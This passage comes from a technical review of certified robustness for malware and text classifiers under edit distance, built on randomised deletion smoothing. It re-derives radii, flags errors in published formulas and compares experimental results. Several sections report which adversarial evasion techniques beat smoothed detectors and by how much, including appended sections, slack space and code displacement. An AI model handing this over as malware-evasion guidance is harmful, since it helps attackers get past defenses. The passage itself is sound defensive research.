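If the attacker replaces a substitution with an insertion, the first term stays the same and the second becomes smaller, so the bound rises. Replacing a substitution with a deletion divides the bound by p, which also raises it if it is positive. The worst case is therefore r substitutions, so the formula for substitutions also covers an attacker who can use all three operations.

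### Why the usual proof does not work here

Proofs for randomised smoothing normally use the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from statistics about the best way to tell two probability distributions apart. The lemma identifies the base model with the lowest possible vote share on x′ among those with the measured share on x. That model votes against y on the copies that are most typical of x′ compared with x. Zargarbashi and colleagues describe the case of images with Gaussian noise, where the comparison depends only on a copy's position along the line between the two images, so the proof leads to a short formula.

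For deletion, the probability of obtaining a particular copy z from x is

N(z, x) · p^(|x| − |z|) · (1 − p)^|z|,

where N(z, x) is the number of ways to choose elements of x that spell out z. Applying the lemma would require these counts for an enormous number of possible copies, and then a search for the worst x′ in the edit ball. Huang and colleagues consider this intractable.

The proof ignores the counts, so it can underestimate robustness. If a file consists of 1,000 zero bytes and the attacker inserts another zero, the shortened copies have almost the same distribution as before, but the proof still assumes that every copy containing the new zero could be classified the other way.

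### Radii for weaker attackers

An attacker who cannot substitute faces a larger certified radius. With insertions only, the original file is itself the common subsequence, so a = 0 and b = r. The share of votes for the predicted class can shrink by at most a factor of p^r:

μ(x′) ≥ μ · p^r.

With deletions only, the attacked file is the common subsequence, so a = r and b = 0. The bound then limits the votes against the predicted class, which can grow by at most a factor of 1/p^r:

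1 − μ(x′) ≤ (1 − μ) / p^r.

The table gives the radius for each attacker before rounding down. The last column again uses p = 0.995, μ = 0.9 and ν = 0.5.

| What the attacker can do | Certified radius | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Substitute, with or without the other operations | log(1 + ν − μ) / log p | 101 |
| Insert only | log(ν/μ) / log p | 117 |
| Delete only | log((1 − μ)/(1 − ν)) / log p | 321 |
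| Insert and delete | the smaller of the insert-only and delete-only radii | 117 |

The radius for deletions is so much larger because the votes against the prediction start at 10% and must grow fivefold to reach 50%, while the votes for it need to shrink only by a factor of 1.8, from 90% to 50%.

If an attacker can both insert and delete, we need to find the worst split of r edits between the two. If t = p^i, the lower bound is t − (1 − μ)t²/p^r. This is a downward-curving parabola in t, so its minimum is at one end of the range, where the edits are all insertions or all deletions.

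### The direction of edits in the published table

The table of radii in *RS-Del* is easy to misread because the formulas for insertions and deletions are swapped relative to the paper's threat model. The threat model counts edits from the clean file to the attacked one, but the table's derivation counts them in the opposite direction.

In our example, reading the insertion row as insertions by the attacker gives a radius of 321, which is too large. Suppose the attacker inserts 118 copies of a byte value that does not occur in the file, and h classifies every copy of the file containing that value as benign. The attacked file can then receive a malicious vote only if deletion removes all 118 inserted bytes. Its share of malicious votes is 0.9 × 0.995^118, or about 0.498, so the prediction changes. With 117 inserted bytes the share is 0.501, which agrees with the radius in the table above.

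The published rows are correct for a detector that certifies the file it receives. Against an attacker who can only insert, the certificate has to cover deletions from that file. At a vote share of 0.9, the attacker therefore faces a radius of 117 around a clean file, while the operator has a radius of 321 around a received file.

### Different thresholds for malware and harmless files

Malware authors rarely try to make a harmless file look malicious, so using the same voting threshold for both classes protects benign files more than necessary. Huang and colleagues therefore allow a separate threshold for each class. With two classes, the detector calls a file malicious if the share of malicious votes is at least ν, and benign if the share of benign votes is above 1 − ν.

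The same radius formula applies to both classes, with ν for malicious files and 1 − ν for benign ones. The table shows the largest possible radius at p = 0.995 against all three operations. A file reaches this radius only if its true vote share is 100%.

| Malicious votes needed | Largest radius, malicious file | Largest radius, benign file |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 138 | 138 |
| 25% | 276 | 57 |
| 10% | 459 | 21 |
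| 5% | 597 | 10 |
| 1% | 918 | 2 |

Lowering the threshold for labeling a file malicious increases the certified radius even when the vote isn't unanimous. If 90% of the votes are for "malicious", reducing it from 50% to 5% raises the radius from 101 to 378 edits.

Low thresholds also require more accurate sampling. If all 4,000 copies vote malicious, the largest radius the procedure can report at a threshold of 50% is 137, one less than the theoretical maximum. At a threshold of 1%, it is about 904, compared with a theoretical maximum of 918, because the small gap between the measured bound and 100% matters more when the threshold is also small.

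A 5% threshold would cause many false alarms if the base model often misclassified fragments of harmless files as malware. Huang and colleagues compensate by making the base model less likely to label a fragment malicious, and in their tests this kept the rates of false alarms and missed malware nearly constant.

However, the operator of a deployed detector can use a benign verdict at the 5% threshold to rule out a malicious original only within 10 edits of the received file. The protection comes instead from the larger certified radius of malicious files. If malware has a certified radius of 597, no file within 597 edits of it can receive a benign verdict. The detector will therefore also classify any legitimate program within that distance as malware.

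The published formula for an attacker who can both insert and delete also has an error at thresholds below one half. It always uses the ratio ν/μ, which is correct for thresholds of one half or more but can give too large a radius below that. Suppose h classifies every non-empty copy as malicious and only the empty one as benign. For a 460-byte file, the share of copies classified as malicious is 1 − 0.995^460, or about 0.90. At a threshold of 5%, the published formula gives a radius of 576, yet deleting all 460 bytes leaves an empty file, which is always classified as benign. Taking the smaller of the two single-operation radii gives 449, which is consistent with this 460-deletion attack. Huang and colleagues' malware experiments measure radii for substitutions and for all three operations, so the error does not affect them.

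### Cheaper certificates that hold on average

Certifying one file with these settings takes 5,000 runs of the base model. Zargarbashi and colleagues proposed a way to avoid most of this work by accepting a weaker guarantee. Their method, ProxC, replaces the certificate with a cheap test, the proxy, which approves or rejects each prediction. It guarantees that

Pr[f(x′) ≠ f(x) and the proxy approves x′] ≤ α

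when an attacker changes each clean input x into some x′ within the allowed ball. The tolerance α is usually 5%. This is a marginal guarantee, meaning that the probability is an average over the inputs the system is likely to meet. An ordinary smoothing certificate makes a separate guarantee for each input.

To set up the proxy, the researchers collect a few hundred unlabelled inputs of the kind the system will receive and run the full certificate on each one. They also make one randomly altered copy of each input and record the base model's confidence in the predicted class. The proxy will approve an input when this confidence exceeds a cut-off λ. Only inputs that the full certificate rejects can lead to false approvals, so the method chooses the lowest λ for which

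(1 + number of uncertified inputs with confidence above λ) / (n + 1) ≤ α_r,

where n is the number of inputs collected. The limit α_r is stricter than α because an attacker may be able to raise the chance of approval.

Once λ is set, approving an input takes one run of the base model. Choosing the predicted class takes another 50, so in the image experiments the total fell from 2,000 runs to 51. The system can also run the full certificate whenever the proxy rejects an input. This certifies more inputs but saves less computation, with a speed-up of about 2.4 times at a small radius on images.

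For text, Zargarbashi and colleagues tested a classifier that sorts news articles into four topics. They used the deletion certificates from *CERT-ED*, in which Huang and colleagues extended the method to more than two classes.

| Radius in tokens | Approved by the full certificate | Approved by the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.3% | 70.7% |
| 2 | 77.9% | 45.2% |
| 3 | 61.8% | 23.9% |
| 5 | 14.6% | 4.5% |

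The proxy loses much of the coverage beyond one edit. It also has the direction problem, because its results apply to a different attacker from the one the paper names. Zargarbashi and colleagues describe the proxy as covering r insertions and set α_r = p^r · α, using bounds that follow Huang and colleagues' formulas.

If the attacker deletes r tokens, random deletion from the original removes the same r tokens with probability p^r. The chance of approval can therefore grow by at most a factor of 1/p^r, and p^r · α is the right limit. But if the attacker inserts r tokens, at least one of them survives in a copy with probability 1 − p^r, and a single surviving token might make the base model confident enough for approval. The chance of approval could then rise from zero to 1 − p^r. The proxy results therefore hold for deletions, but this argument does not establish them for insertions.

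The average can also hide higher error rates for some classes. On a standard set of small images, about 12% of the proxy's approvals for cats and deer at one radius were false by the researchers' measure, although the overall rate stayed within its limit. The researchers also assume that the attacker does not control which clean inputs arrive, but a malware author can choose which program to disguise and submit variants of it repeatedly. They suggest using the proxy for tasks that can tolerate occasional errors, such as auditing large datasets or deciding which inputs need the full certificate.

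### Certifying edits to a dataset

The elements of a sequence can also be whole images or prompts. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) applied RS-Del to a problem in interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally. Researchers in this field look for circuits, small parts of a network that account for a particular behaviour. For example, to find the circuit for recognising crocodiles, a search algorithm examines how the network responds to a set of crocodile pictures. Replacing a few of the pictures can change which neurons the algorithm selects.

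Anani and colleagues treat the set of examples as the sequence. One edit adds, removes or replaces an example. They delete each example with probability p, run the search on what remains, and repeat this 1,000 times. Each neuron or connection then has a vote share, the fraction of runs that included it in the circuit. If that share exceeds a threshold τ, the component is in the circuit. If the share of runs that excluded it exceeds τ, it is out, and otherwise the method abstains. The radius is

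r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋,

which is the formula for all three operations with μ = τ and ν = 0.5.

The image experiments used 50 pictures per class, p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, which gives a radius of one edit. The experiments on a small language model used 100 prompts per task and deletion rates up to 0.99, with radii up to 59. At a deletion rate of 0.99, each run of the search uses only one prompt on average. The resulting circuits were smaller than those from the unmodified search and generally at least as accurate. On ordinary test images, the best certified circuits kept 34% of the neurons and classified 95% of the images correctly, while the best uncertified ones kept 70% and classified 83% correctly.

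The theorem in *Certified Circuits* states that every component the method places in or out of the circuit keeps that status after any r edits. The proof shows only that the majority of runs cannot switch from including a component to excluding it, or the reverse. The vote share can still fall below τ, and the method would then abstain. With the settings for images, one edit could reduce a share of 0.96 to 0.56, which is still a majority but far below τ = 0.95. Because the method leaves out components on which it abstains, the circuit could change after a single edit.

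The proof guarantees that a component stays in the circuit after r edits only if its original vote share exceeds τ + 1 − p^r. With the image settings and one edit, this threshold is 1.35, but a vote share can't exceed 1.

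## How smoothed malware detectors performed in tests

Huang and colleagues ran the first tests of RS-Del on two collections of Windows programs. The smaller, Sleipnir2, has about 69,500 files, half of them malicious. The malware came from VirusShare, a public repository. No similar repository existed for harmless programs, so the researchers installed more than 300 software packages on a Windows 7 virtual machine and took program files from it.

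VTFeed, the VirusTotal dataset, has about 278,000 files from two weeks in 2020. A file counts as malicious if at least 40 of 68 antivirus products flagged it, and as benign if none did. The dataset leaves out files flagged by 1 to 39 products, which probably makes the task easier than real malware detection. The researchers couldn't use VTFeed on their computing cluster under its terms of use, so they tried most settings only on Sleipnir2.

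The base model was MalConv. The researchers adjusted its cut-off so that each detector raised false alarms on 0.5% of the harmless test files.

### Accuracy and certified radius

The table shows the results when the elements are bytes and the attacker can use all three operations. The last column gives the radius for a file whose true vote share is 100%.

| Dataset | Deletion rate | Accuracy | Median certified radius | Largest possible radius |
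|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleipnir2 | no smoothing | 98.9% | – | – |
| | 90% | 97.1% | 6 | 6 |
| | 95% | 97.8% | 13 | 13 |
| | 97% | 97.4% | 22 | 22 |
| | 99% | 98.1% | 68 | 68 |
| | 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 | 138 |
| | 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 | 692 |
| VTFeed | no smoothing | 98.9% | – | – |
| | 97% | 92.1% | 22 | 22 |
| | 99% | 86.9% | 68 | 68 |

Huang and colleagues consider a deletion rate of 99.5% the best compromise on Sleipnir2. At that rate, the detector had a certified accuracy of 91% at an edit distance of 128 bytes. Its median certified radius was 137 bytes, about 0.06% of the size of a typical file.

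Accuracy fell by 2.4 percentage points, almost entirely because the detector missed more malware. With false alarms held at 0.5%, it missed 6.8% of malware, up from 1.8%.

The losses on VTFeed were larger. The researchers write that accuracy was at most 7% below the unsmoothed detector's, but this holds only at the 97% deletion rate. At 99%, their table shows a drop of 12 points. If false alarms stayed at 0.5%, the detector must have missed about a quarter of the malware at that rate. In return, it gained a median radius of 68 bytes.

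The paper reports no VTFeed result at the 99.5% deletion rate, so the 91% figure comes from Sleipnir2, where deletion did less harm. This may be because all of Sleipnir2's harmless files came from a single virtual machine. Even a small fragment might be enough to identify a file's source, which is easier than recognising malware.

The median radii are almost as large as the method allows. A radius of 137 at the 99.5% deletion rate requires at least 3,994 of the 4,000 copies used for certification to receive the same label, and at least half of the test files met that standard. A more accurate base model could therefore barely raise the median, and a larger increase would require a higher deletion rate or a lower voting threshold.

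Surprisingly, a random 0.5% of a file's bytes is often enough to classify it. Huang and colleagues suggest that some signals survive deletion, such as the file's size or how often each byte value occurs, and that others appear in several places. They also say that the 1,000 copies the detector combines cover almost all of the file, even at a deletion rate of 99.9%, but the expected coverage at that rate is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. Coverage also can't explain why the votes are nearly unanimous, because each vote depends on only one copy.

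The training procedure may have contributed to the drop in accuracy at 99.9%. To keep training stable, the researchers made sure every shortened training file had at least 500 bytes, but they did not apply this minimum in the tests. A typical Sleipnir2 file of about 250,000 bytes shrinks to about 250 bytes at that rate, so the network had to classify fragments shorter than any it had trained on.

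### Bytes compared with instructions

Huang and colleagues repeated the Sleipnir2 tests with machine instructions as the elements. At the 99.5% rate, accuracy was 96.8%, compared with 96.5% for bytes, and the median radius was again 137. At 99.9%, accuracy was 86.1% and the median radius was 689.

The radius hardly changes because the formula depends only on the vote share, the threshold and the deletion rate. The votes were nearly unanimous in both cases, so both medians are just below the same maximum of 138. The unit does change, so each of the 137 edits can now replace a whole instruction.

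Most of a file, though, including headers and data, may still have been counted byte by byte. The median radius was 0.0589% of the sequence length for instructions and 0.0555% for bytes. The radii were nearly equal in absolute terms, so a typical file must have had only about 6% fewer elements after Ghidra cut it into instructions. If an average instruction has three or four bytes, less than a tenth of the file was in instructions that Ghidra recognised.

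### Lower thresholds for malware

The researchers also tested lower voting thresholds for the malicious class at the 99.5% deletion rate, readjusting the base model each time to keep the false alarm rate at 0.5%.

| Malicious votes needed | Malware missed | Median radius, malicious files | Median radius, benign files |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.8% | 137 | 137 |
| 10% | 6.8% | 455 | 20 |
| 5% | 6.6% | 578 | 10 |
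| 1% | 7.1% | 582 | 1 |
| 0.5% | 6.9% | 506 | 0 |

Lowering the threshold from 50% to 5% more than quadrupled the median radius for malware without increasing the share of malware missed. Lowering it below 5% brought almost no further gain, although the largest possible radius kept rising, to 918 bytes at a threshold of 1%.

The readjustment explains this result. If 1% of the votes is enough to classify a file as malicious, the base model must almost never label a fragment of a harmless program malicious. Adjusting the model this way also makes it label fewer fragments of malware malicious. The median radii imply that the typical malicious vote share was at least 99% at the 5% threshold, but only about 96% at the 1% threshold.

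### Deleting compared with masking

No earlier method certified robustness under edit distance, so Huang and colleagues compared RS-Del with randomised ablation, which replaces bytes with a mask symbol instead of removing them. Randomised ablation's certificates cover only substitutions. When RS-Del deleted bytes at the same rate as ablation masked them, RS-Del had higher certified accuracy on Sleipnir2 at every radius, even though its certificates also cover insertions and deletions.

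The difference between deletion and masking probably has more to do with training than with the proofs. The researchers prove that deletion gives at least as good a bound as masking when the vote shares are equal, but the two bounds are almost equal for files of hundreds of thousands of bytes. MalConv learned more slowly from masked files and ended with a higher training error, even after the researchers changed the training procedure to help it. Better training on masked files might narrow the gap.

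### Attacks on the smoothed detector

The researchers also tested the detector against the five attacks whose edit distances they had measured. They used 500 malicious files from Sleipnir2 and 100 from VTFeed, and did not limit the number of edits. An attack succeeded on a file if at least one of five attempts changed the detector's verdict from malicious to benign.

In a direct attack, the attacker searches for a file that evades the smoothed detector. In a transferred attack, the attacker finds a file that evades ordinary MalConv and then tries it on the smoothed detector. The table gives the attacks' success rates, so lower numbers are better for the defender.

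| Attack | Dataset | Unsmoothed | Smoothed, direct | Smoothed, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code displacement, white-box | Sleipnir2 | 73.8% | 56.7% | 0.4% |
| | VTFeed | 94.1% | 74.5% | 0% |
| Slack space, white-box | Sleipnir2 | 57.9% | 85.3% | 2.9% |
| | VTFeed | 96.0% | 43.9% | 1.0% |
| Code displacement, black-box | Sleipnir2 | 0.8% | 0% | 0% |
| | VTFeed | 10.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Header fields, black-box | Sleipnir2 | 0.6% | 0% | 0% |
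| | VTFeed | 1.0% | 0% | 0% |
| DOS header, black-box | both | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Appended sections, black-box | Sleipnir2 | 99.2% | 54.1% | 99.6% |
| | VTFeed | 76.2% | 100% | 100% |

Huang and colleagues conclude that the smoothed detector did at least as well as the unsmoothed one against four of the six attacks. But the two header attacks rarely worked even on the unsmoothed detector, so their results provide little evidence about smoothing. The clearest improvement was against code displacement, where the white-box attack success rate fell by 17 to 20 percentage points but remained above 50%.

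The DOS-header attack surprisingly failed on ordinary MalConv in Huang and colleagues' tests. Demetrio and colleagues evaded MalConv with 52 of 60 files by changing the same part of the header, but Huang and colleagues used a black-box version of the attack and trained their own network. Because the attack failed even without smoothing, their tests provide almost no evidence about whether smoothing stops small attacks that would otherwise succeed, which is the purpose of the certificates.

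Smoothing made attacks more successful in two cases. The success rate of slack-space attacks on Sleipnir2 rose from 57.9% to 85.3%, and that of appended sections on VTFeed rose from 76.2% to 100%. The researchers suggest that these attacks add or change so much content that they obscure the signs of malware. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why smoothing helped against each attack on the other dataset.

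Even the improvement against appended sections on Sleipnir2 is doubtful. Attacks run directly on the smoothed detector succeeded on 54.1% of files, but attacks developed against ordinary MalConv and then transferred succeeded on 99.6%. Almost every file therefore had a version that evaded the smoothed detector, and the direct search often failed to find one.

The other attacks transferred poorly, but a low transfer rate is reassuring only if the attacker has no access to the smoothed detector. The white-box results also depend on how well the researchers adapted the attacks. These attacks use gradients, which indicate how a small change in the input would affect the output. A count of votes has no useful gradient, so the researchers replaced the votes with an average of the base model's scores. A better substitute might raise the success rates.

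### Why these attacks do not refute the certificates

The detector in the attack tests used a deletion rate of 97%, so it could certify a radius of at most 22 bytes. The median displacement attack was 17.2 KB from the original file, nearly 800 times that radius, so its success does not contradict any certificate.

Large attacks can succeed because random deletion has almost no chance of removing every altered byte. With 17,200 altered bytes and a deletion rate of 97%, a shortened copy keeps about 500 of them on average. Appending content has an even greater effect. If an attacker appends two million bytes of harmless software to a 250,000-byte program, those bytes make up almost nine-tenths of each shortened copy. A base model that relies on byte frequencies would likely classify such a copy as benign.

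Huang and colleagues write that both header attacks tend to fall within their certificates. The DOS-header attack, with a median edit distance of 58 bytes, does so at a deletion rate of 99.5% but not at the 97% rate they used in the attack tests. At 97%, only the header-field attack, with a median of 17 bytes, typically falls within the certified distance of 22 bytes.

### Later tests by other groups

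In *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (2024), Gibert, Le and colleagues compared random deletion with their own method. They used about 77,000 Windows programs of at most one megabyte, training on the older files and testing on the newest. Smoothed MalConv was 98.1% accurate, compared with 97.0% for the ordinary version.

They then attacked 500 malicious files directly. This table gives the share that MalConv still detected, so higher numbers are better.

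| Attack | Unsmoothed | Smoothed |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 bytes in slack space and at the end of the file | 85.0% | 73.8% |
| 4,096 bytes inserted after the headers | 35.6% | 77.2% |
| Ten sections from harmless programs | 26.2% | 91.8% |
| Content in enlarged gaps between sections | 22.2% | 68.6% |
| Combination of several techniques | 33.0% | 66.0% |

Smoothing helped against every attack except the first. The result for added sections looks far better than Huang and colleagues' results on VTFeed, but Gibert and colleagues limited the added content in proportion to file size. The benefit also varied between networks. For MalConvGCT, a later version of MalConv, smoothing reduced detection under the combined attack from 81.0% to 66.8%.

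However, this was not a faithful replication. Gibert and colleagues write that they removed each byte with a probability of 3%, "as in their original papers", but Huang and colleagues had removed 97% in their attack tests. If 3% is not a misprint, each copy kept almost the whole file, and the radius formula could not certify even one edit. Gibert and colleagues also used only 20 copies per prediction.

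Ponte and colleagues retrained four networks on about 600,000 programs, with and without random deletion. They measured robustness as an average detection rate over attacks of increasing edit distance.

| Network | F1, unsmoothed | F1, smoothed | Robustness, unsmoothed | Robustness, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| BBDnn | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| NGramConv | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
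| AvastStyleConv | 0.78 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

Smoothing lowered the robustness of the two strongest networks and slightly raised that of the two weakest. Ponte and colleagues could not feasibly attack the smoothed detectors directly, so they used only transferred attacks, which should have favoured the smoothed detectors. The researchers suspect the same weakness as in the appended-section results, which is that many of the fragments look harmless when an attacker adds parts of harmless programs.

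BBDnn's unsmoothed score may be partly due to its short input. The model reads only about the first 100,000 bytes of a file, so much of the added content may fall outside that range.

These scores are averages over edit distances of up to several megabytes, so performance within the certified radius of 137 bytes has a negligible effect on them. The F1 comparison is also imperfect, because the researchers set the unsmoothed detectors to a false-alarm rate of 1% but used a simple majority vote for the smoothed ones.

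Neither group measured certified radii for edit distance. Ponte and colleagues ruled it out because it would take about 4,000 copies of every file. *AdaptDel* (Huang and colleagues), the follow-up by four of the original researchers, tested its improved method on four language tasks rather than on malware.

### Computing cost

At a deletion rate of 95%, Huang and colleagues needed 65 hours of computing time to certify the 13,904 test files in Sleipnir2, or about 17 seconds per file. Ordinary MalConv classified the same files in five minutes. Certifying edits to instructions took 140 hours, and masking took 210. Certifying the 27,832 test files in VTFeed took 500 hours at a 97% deletion rate.

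To classify a one-megabyte file at a 99% deletion rate, the program took 8.8 seconds to make 1,000 shortened copies and only 0.04 seconds to run MalConv on them. Most of this time could probably be saved, because the researchers had not optimised the deletion step, which ran on the CPU while the network ran on a GPU.

The network itself takes longer to run without a graphics card. In Ponte and colleagues' tests on an ordinary processor, MalConv's speed scores correspond to about 0.02 seconds per file without smoothing and 1.7 seconds with smoothing over 100 copies. But smoothing cut training time from 19.5 hours to 2.9 because the files were shorter.

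Smoothed BBDnn came 22nd of 30 detectors in the benchmark's overall ranking, but rose to fourth when Ponte and colleagues left speed out of the score.

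## Edit distance in text classification

An attacker can substitute, insert and delete parts of a text, just as in a program file. Published attacks on text classifiers replace words with synonyms, add or remove words, and misspell words by changing characters. Although a text doesn't have to run as a program does, an edit may change its meaning, and then the classifier should change its answer.

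### Character edits and word edits

Changing "likes" to "hates" takes one edit if the tokens are words and three if they are characters. A word edit can introduce a word of any length, so a certificate for a few character edits doesn't guarantee robustness to even one word edit. However, a certificate for 2r word edits also covers r character edits, because each character edit amounts to at most two word edits.

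The attacker and the model can use different tokenizers, the rules that cut a text into tokens. In *CERT-ED*, Huang and colleagues count the attacker's edits in words separated by spaces, while their base model, the pretrained language model RoBERTa, cuts text into pieces of words from a vocabulary of 50,265. Smoothing deletes whole words, joins the rest and passes the shortened text to RoBERTa, which tokenizes it again. The proof makes no assumptions about what happens after deletion, so the model's tokenizer does not affect the radius formula. This is useful because a misspelling can break one of RoBERTa's pieces into several, and a threat model that counted those pieces would then count one changed letter as several edits.

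Huang and colleagues point out that their method can also count edits in characters if the attacker's tokenizer works on characters, but all their experiments count words. Counting characters would make the base model's task much harder. Certifying even one edit against all three operations requires a deletion rate above 50%. Deleting half the words in a text still leaves whole words, but deleting half the characters in "Elections in Spain" might leave "Ectn nSan".

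### When a small edit changes the meaning

"He likes cats" and "He hates cats" differ by one word. If a sentiment classifier labels the first sentence positive with a certified radius of one word, it must label the second positive too, so the certificate guarantees a wrong answer on the second sentence.

The certified radii around two correctly classified texts with different labels must add up to less than the distance between them, as with a legitimate program and a malicious copy of it. The two sentences here are one word edit apart, so both radii must be zero if the edits are words. If the edits are characters, the distance is three, which allows a radius of 1 around each sentence.

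A paraphrase can be many edits from the original sentence. For example, "He is fond of felines" is four word edits from "He likes cats". But because "He likes cats" is so short, every text of up to four words is also within four edits of it, including "He hates cats". A certificate large enough to cover the paraphrase would require the classifier to give all these texts the same label.

In *AdaptDel*, Huang and colleagues concede that edit distance is a "syntactic surrogate" for attacks that preserve meaning. In *CERT-ED*, they acknowledge that attackers may make many edits and that a few edits can change the meaning in some tasks. They give the example of sentiment analysis, where the answer may depend on a single adjective, whereas fake news detection usually relies on features spread across the text.

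Their results fit this explanation. IMDB film reviews average 231 words and SpamAssassin emails 228, so length can't explain the difference in certified radii. The radii here are measured in words.

| Deletion rate | Largest possible radius | Median radius, film reviews | Median radius, emails | Accuracy, film reviews | Accuracy, emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3 | 1 | 3 | 89.6% | 97.8% |
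| 90% | 6 | 2 | 6 | 88.3% | 97.8% |
| 95% | 13 | 3 | 10 | 85.6% | 97.8% |
| 99% | 68 | 6 | 25 | 68.0% | 84.2% |

The emails may also be easier to classify for other reasons. Huang and colleagues describe SpamAssassin as the simplest of their datasets.

### Synonyms, misspellings and spam

One reply to the objection is to let the attacker replace words only with synonyms from a fixed list, as several earlier certificates do. This rules out changing "likes" to "hates", but the guarantee depends on the quality of the list, and two words may be synonyms in one sentence but not in another. The restriction also excludes attackers who insert or delete words.

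Another approach is to allow only a few character edits. *LipsLev*, a set of conference slides (Abad Rocamora, 2025), uses a headline from the class "World" that begins "Elections in Spain". Two character edits change this to "Elections.in Sain". A reader would still recognise the headline as world news, so the classifier should still label it "World". A single character edit can change the correct label, as when "The film is not good" becomes "The film is now good", but this is much rarer than with word edits.

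The objection also matters less for some tasks than for others. Few people have a reason to disguise the topic of a news story. Huang and colleagues used news topics and film reviews because earlier researchers had, and added one dataset of spam and two of unreliable news, where attackers would have more to gain. A spammer has to keep the offer or the link, and changing a few other words rarely turns an advertisement into a legitimate email, so the correct label usually stays the same within a small edit ball.

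None of these replies deals with paraphrase. A spammer can have a language model rewrite an entire email, which makes large edits easy, just as packing does for malware. A certificate that covers edits of up to six words doesn't protect against such a rewrite.

### The certified radius with more than two classes

CERT-ED extends deletion smoothing from two classes to any number. Let μ₁ be a lower bound on the vote share of the predicted class and μ₂ an upper bound on the share of the runner-up. As in the two-class proof, r substitutions can affect at most a share 1 − p^r of the copies, and in the worst case all of these switch from the predicted class to the runner-up. The prediction is safe if

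μ₁ − (1 − p^r) > μ₂ + (1 − p^r),

which gives a certified radius of

r = ⌊log(1 − (μ₁ − μ₂)/2) / log p⌋.

As before, substitutions are the worst case, so the formula covers all three operations. With two classes, μ₂ = 1 − μ₁, and the formula reduces to the earlier one with a threshold of one half.

With more than two classes, the predicted class doesn't need a majority. Suppose p = 0.9 and the vote shares are 45% for the predicted class and 15% for the runner-up. After one substitution, the predicted class has at least 35% and the runner-up has at most 25%. After two, the bounds are 26% and 34%, so the runner-up could win and the certified radius is 1.

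### Certified cardinality

Huang and colleagues compared CERT-ED with RanMASK, which adapts randomised ablation to text and so certifies only substitutions. A Levenshtein radius of 2 also covers insertions and deletions, so comparing it directly with a Hamming radius of 2 would be unfair to CERT-ED. The researchers therefore also counted the texts each certificate covers, which they call its certified cardinality.

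The Levenshtein ball around a text contains texts of other lengths. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), a paper on how closely language models reproduce their training data, shows that at radius 2 or more, it can also contain more texts of the original length than the Hamming ball of the same radius, which allows only substitutions.

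For a text of 38 words and a vocabulary of 50,265, the Hamming ball of radius 2 has about 1.8 × 10¹² members. The lower bound on the size of the Levenshtein ball of the same radius is about 5.6 × 10¹², roughly three times as large. Raising the Levenshtein radius from 2 to 3 multiplies the bound by about 860,000.

Differences in cardinality mostly reflect the number of edits, since each additional edited word adds about six orders of magnitude. On SatNews, a collection of satirical and genuine news articles, CERT-ED certified up to 10¹⁰ times as many texts as RanMASK at the same certified accuracy, a difference of only one or two edited words.

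Cardinality is also a poor measure of how many plausible attacks a certificate covers. It counts texts with any vocabulary word at any edited position, so nearly all the texts in the ball are nonsense that no spammer would send.

### Deleting words compared with masking them

The table gives the main results. The deletion or masking rate is 80% for AG-News (a dataset of news topics), 95% for SatNews and 90% for the other datasets. LUN is the second dataset of unreliable news.

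| Dataset | Average words | Accuracy, unsmoothed | Accuracy, RanMASK | Accuracy, CERT-ED | Median radius, RanMASK | Median radius, CERT-ED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News | 38 | 94.8% | 93.9% | 93.3% | 2 | 2 |
| IMDB | 231 | 93.5% | 86.9% | 88.3% | 2 | 2 |
| SpamAssassin | 228 | 98.0% | 97.7% | 97.8% | 6 | 6 |
| LUN | 270 | 99.2% | 97.9% | 98.3% | 6 | 6 |
| SatNews | 385 | 94.2% | 90.1% | 92.1% | 7 | 8 |

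CERT-ED was slightly more accurate on four of the five datasets, and its median radius was at least as large on all of them.

AG-News was the exception. At a rate of 90%, RanMASK had higher accuracy there and a larger median radius, 4 words compared with 3. Masking preserves the length of the text and the position of each remaining word, which seems to help when only a few words remain. On long texts, the many mask symbols may instead make classification harder. On IMDB at a rate of 95%, RanMASK's accuracy fell to 50%, no better than guessing.

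Deletion was also faster. Certifying a film review took 3.3 seconds on average, compared with 13.3 seconds for masking.

The researchers then ran each of five published attacks both directly and by transfer from the unsmoothed model. CERT-ED kept more of its accuracy than RanMASK in 38 of the 50 comparisons. For instance, TextFooler, which substitutes words, cut the unsmoothed spam filter's accuracy to 36.2%, while CERT-ED stayed at 95.5% and RanMASK at 93.9%.

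CERT-ED often did worse than RanMASK against the two attacks that insert words, although its certificates cover insertions and RanMASK's do not. On AG-News, its accuracy under Clare, one of these attacks, was 67.9%, compared with 77.3% for RanMASK. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the ten-minute limit on each attack. CERT-ED runs faster, so the attacker could try an average of 8,891 versions of each text, compared with 4,253 for RanMASK. This probably accounts for some of the gap, but the tests can't show how much. Neither can the certificates, because the attacks could make more edits than the certified radius allows.

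### Text-CRS

Zhang and colleagues had already published Text-CRS, which provides certificates against synonym substitution, reordering, insertion and deletion of words within one framework. It represents a text as an array of n word vectors, with padding in any unused rows, and limits how much an attacker can alter the vectors and how far they can be moved within the array.

Huang and colleagues calculated how large those limits must be to cover ordinary edits. Deleting the first word of a five-word text turns its vector into padding and moves it four places to the end, while the other four words each move forward one place, for a total movement of 8. For n words, the total is 2(n − 1), but Text-CRS can certify a total of at most n, even when every vote agrees. Because 2(n − 1) exceeds n when n is greater than 2, Text-CRS guarantees nothing against an arbitrary deletion from a text longer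 than two words.

A single inserted word can also exceed the certificate's limit on changes to the word vectors, because the limits that Zhang and colleagues reported are smaller than the largest distance between two words' vectors.

The calculation assumes that the text fills the array. When padding follows the text, deleting a word takes less movement, so Text-CRS may still cover some deletions from short texts. It is also still useful against reordering, which it measures directly.

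### Adjusting the deletion rate to the length

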